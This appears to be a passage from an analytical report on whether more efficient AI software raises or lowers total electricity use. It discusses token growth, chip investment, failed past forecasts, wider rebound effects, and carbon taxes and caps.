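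Part of the rest must come from new customers joining OpenRouter. But Zhang and colleagues note that its traffic grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across all its products, so OpenRouter's own popularity is unlikely to be the main cause. Token counts also overstate the growth in energy use, because agents reread large amounts of cached text, and rereading takes much less energy per token than writing.

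Better models are a strong candidate for explaining growth in AI use. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable has about 15 times the share of traffic. A developer would have to cut its price to about a fiftieth of its current level to gain as much share. These estimates cover competition between models, so they do not show how much better models raise total use, but they suggest that customers care far more about capability than price.

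Lower prices and greater capability also work together. Few people would use a coding agent that couldn't fix bugs or that cost $1,000 per bug. Growth from agents needed both improvements, so no calculation can neatly divide it between them.

In the meantime, investment limits electricity use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* cites a study that estimates chips' energy efficiency improves about 1.3-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that the electricity needed by each quarter's new chips is growing about 1.9-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.3).

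Companies have strong reasons to keep these chips busy. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so its owner saves little by comparison when it is switched off. Demand for tokens also appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). While that lasts, software that makes an answer cheaper mostly lets the same chips serve more customers, so the rebound is close to 100 per cent and total electricity use depends on how many chips companies install.

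Over several years, more efficient software could lead a company to buy fewer chips if demand for answers is limited, or more if cheaper answers bring in enough extra revenue. The large cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Investors evidently expect the second outcome, but they also expect more capable models, so this spending is not a clean test of the paradox.

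*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* models the American energy system to 2050. In its baseline, AI data centres use about 420 TWh a year in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. Changing the price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 moved the result by no more than 5 per cent. Changing the income elasticity, the percentage rise in demand when incomes rise by 1 per cent, produced results ranging from 56 per cent below the baseline to 146 per cent above it.

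The weak effect of price is less informative than it looks. Those runs held the energy needed for each unit of computing constant, so the price of computing probably changed too little for the elasticity to matter much. The elasticities are also assumptions that the researchers varied. The result is a good reason to doubt any single forecast for 2050, but it does not show how customers would respond if software halved the cost of an answer.

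### The record of failed forecasts

The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet point out that projections of runaway electricity use from computing during the dot-com boom of the early 2000s did not come true. They blame poor data, flawed methods and inaccurate reporting, and say the forecasters overlooked large improvements in data centres' efficiency (cited in Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025, *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*).

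Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that the amount of computing in the world's data centres grew by 550 per cent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only about 6 per cent, to 205 TWh.

These figures are consistent with either a large or a small rebound, though they are often taken as evidence against a large one. Computing grew 6.5-fold and electricity 1.06-fold, so the energy used per unit of computing fell by about 84 per cent. If use had stayed the same, total electricity would have fallen by 84 per cent too, but growth in use cancelled the whole saving. The figures don't show how much of that growth came from cheaper computing and how much from people wanting smartphones and online video anyway. The same question remains open for AI.

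Wiesner and colleagues give two reasons why efficiency may not keep pace this time. First, the easy savings in buildings are mostly gone. Large operators' PUE has levelled off at around 1.1, so removing all remaining overhead would save only about 9 per cent. Second, demand for earlier services was limited because people can watch only so much video. A reasoning model can use extra computing to give a better answer without anyone reading more, so companies may use every saving to make models reason for longer.

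The second argument is plausible for research and software, where a better answer can be worth a lot. But Wiesner and colleagues go too far in calling this demand virtually unbounded. A customer stops paying for extra reasoning when it costs more than it is worth. Models can also become more economical as they improve, as GPT-5.2 did compared with o4-mini. Wiesner and colleagues argue their case without estimating an elasticity.

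The old forecasts failed mostly because they extended a trend in computing and ignored efficiency, which is a good reason to be cautious about today's longer projections and corporate plans. Altman, for example, has said that OpenAI wants to be able to produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure a week. That would add 52 GW a year, more than the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2024. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost almost $2 trillion a year, about four times the $500 billion that Zhang and colleagues cite as the lower bound of forecasts for 2026 capital spending by the four largest American cloud companies.

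Data centres' electricity use rose by about 6 per cent in total over eight years in the 2010s, and by about 12 per cent in each of the five years to 2024.

### Energy use outside the data centre

Cheaper AI can also change how much energy people use elsewhere. Luccioni and colleagues list several ways this can happen, with examples:

| Effect | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct rebound | Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although each generation is more efficient |
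| Indirect rebound | People replace their phones and appliances to get AI features |
| Economy-wide change | Technology companies' power contracts help to finance new wind and solar plants |
| Induced consumption | Advertising that uses AI leads people to buy more |
| Change in the use of time | Someone whom AI saves an hour of work may spend it travelling |

Some of these effects save energy. A study using Google Maps data found that AI-assisted navigation cut emissions by an average of 3.4 per cent. Others could outweigh the electricity used by the models. Microsoft employees estimated that one deal to use AI in Exxon Mobil's oil and gas production could add as much as 640 per cent more carbon than Microsoft aimed to remove from the air that year.

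Luccioni and colleagues' paper is a useful guide to what a full account should include, but it does not show whether AI's overall effect is positive or negative. They mostly give examples instead of measurements, and some of the examples have other explanations. For instance, Nvidia sold more GPUs mainly because companies invested heavily in AI, which they might have done even if the chips had not become more efficient. Luccioni and colleagues call for companies to publish more detailed data.

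*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) estimates how much energy AI can save in each sector, then adds the energy used by the extra demand those savings create and by any entirely new uses. The delivery company UPS, for instance, measured fuel savings of 8 to 10 per cent from route-planning software. If, hypothetically, such software cut fuel per delivery by 10 per cent and the lower cost led to 15 per cent more deliveries, total fuel use would rise by 3.5 per cent.

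The study projects that energy use will rise in sectors where customers respond strongly to lower prices. It describes these increases as conservative because extra output would also need energy in parts of the business that AI does not touch. But the projection for each sector depends on an estimate of how strongly customers respond to price, and the estimates for AI itself have the same weakness.

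### Taxes and caps

Wiesner and colleagues recommend a tax and a cap on resource use to prevent a rebound. The cost figures suggest that a tax on electricity would have to be very large to slow the growth of AI use. If electricity made up 4 per cent of the cost of an answer, a tax that doubled the price of electricity would make the answer cost 4 per cent more. At an elasticity of 1.1, people would ask for about 4 per cent fewer answers. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* likewise concludes that policies that work only through price would have limited influence.

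A cap would limit total use directly, for example by restricting the energy available to data centres in a region. Providers could then serve more customers only by using less energy per answer. Denmark's freeze on new grid connections already works somewhat like this, although its purpose is to protect the grid. However, a cap in one place may only move the load, because a company can build in another country or, where the authorities allow it, install its own gas turbines.
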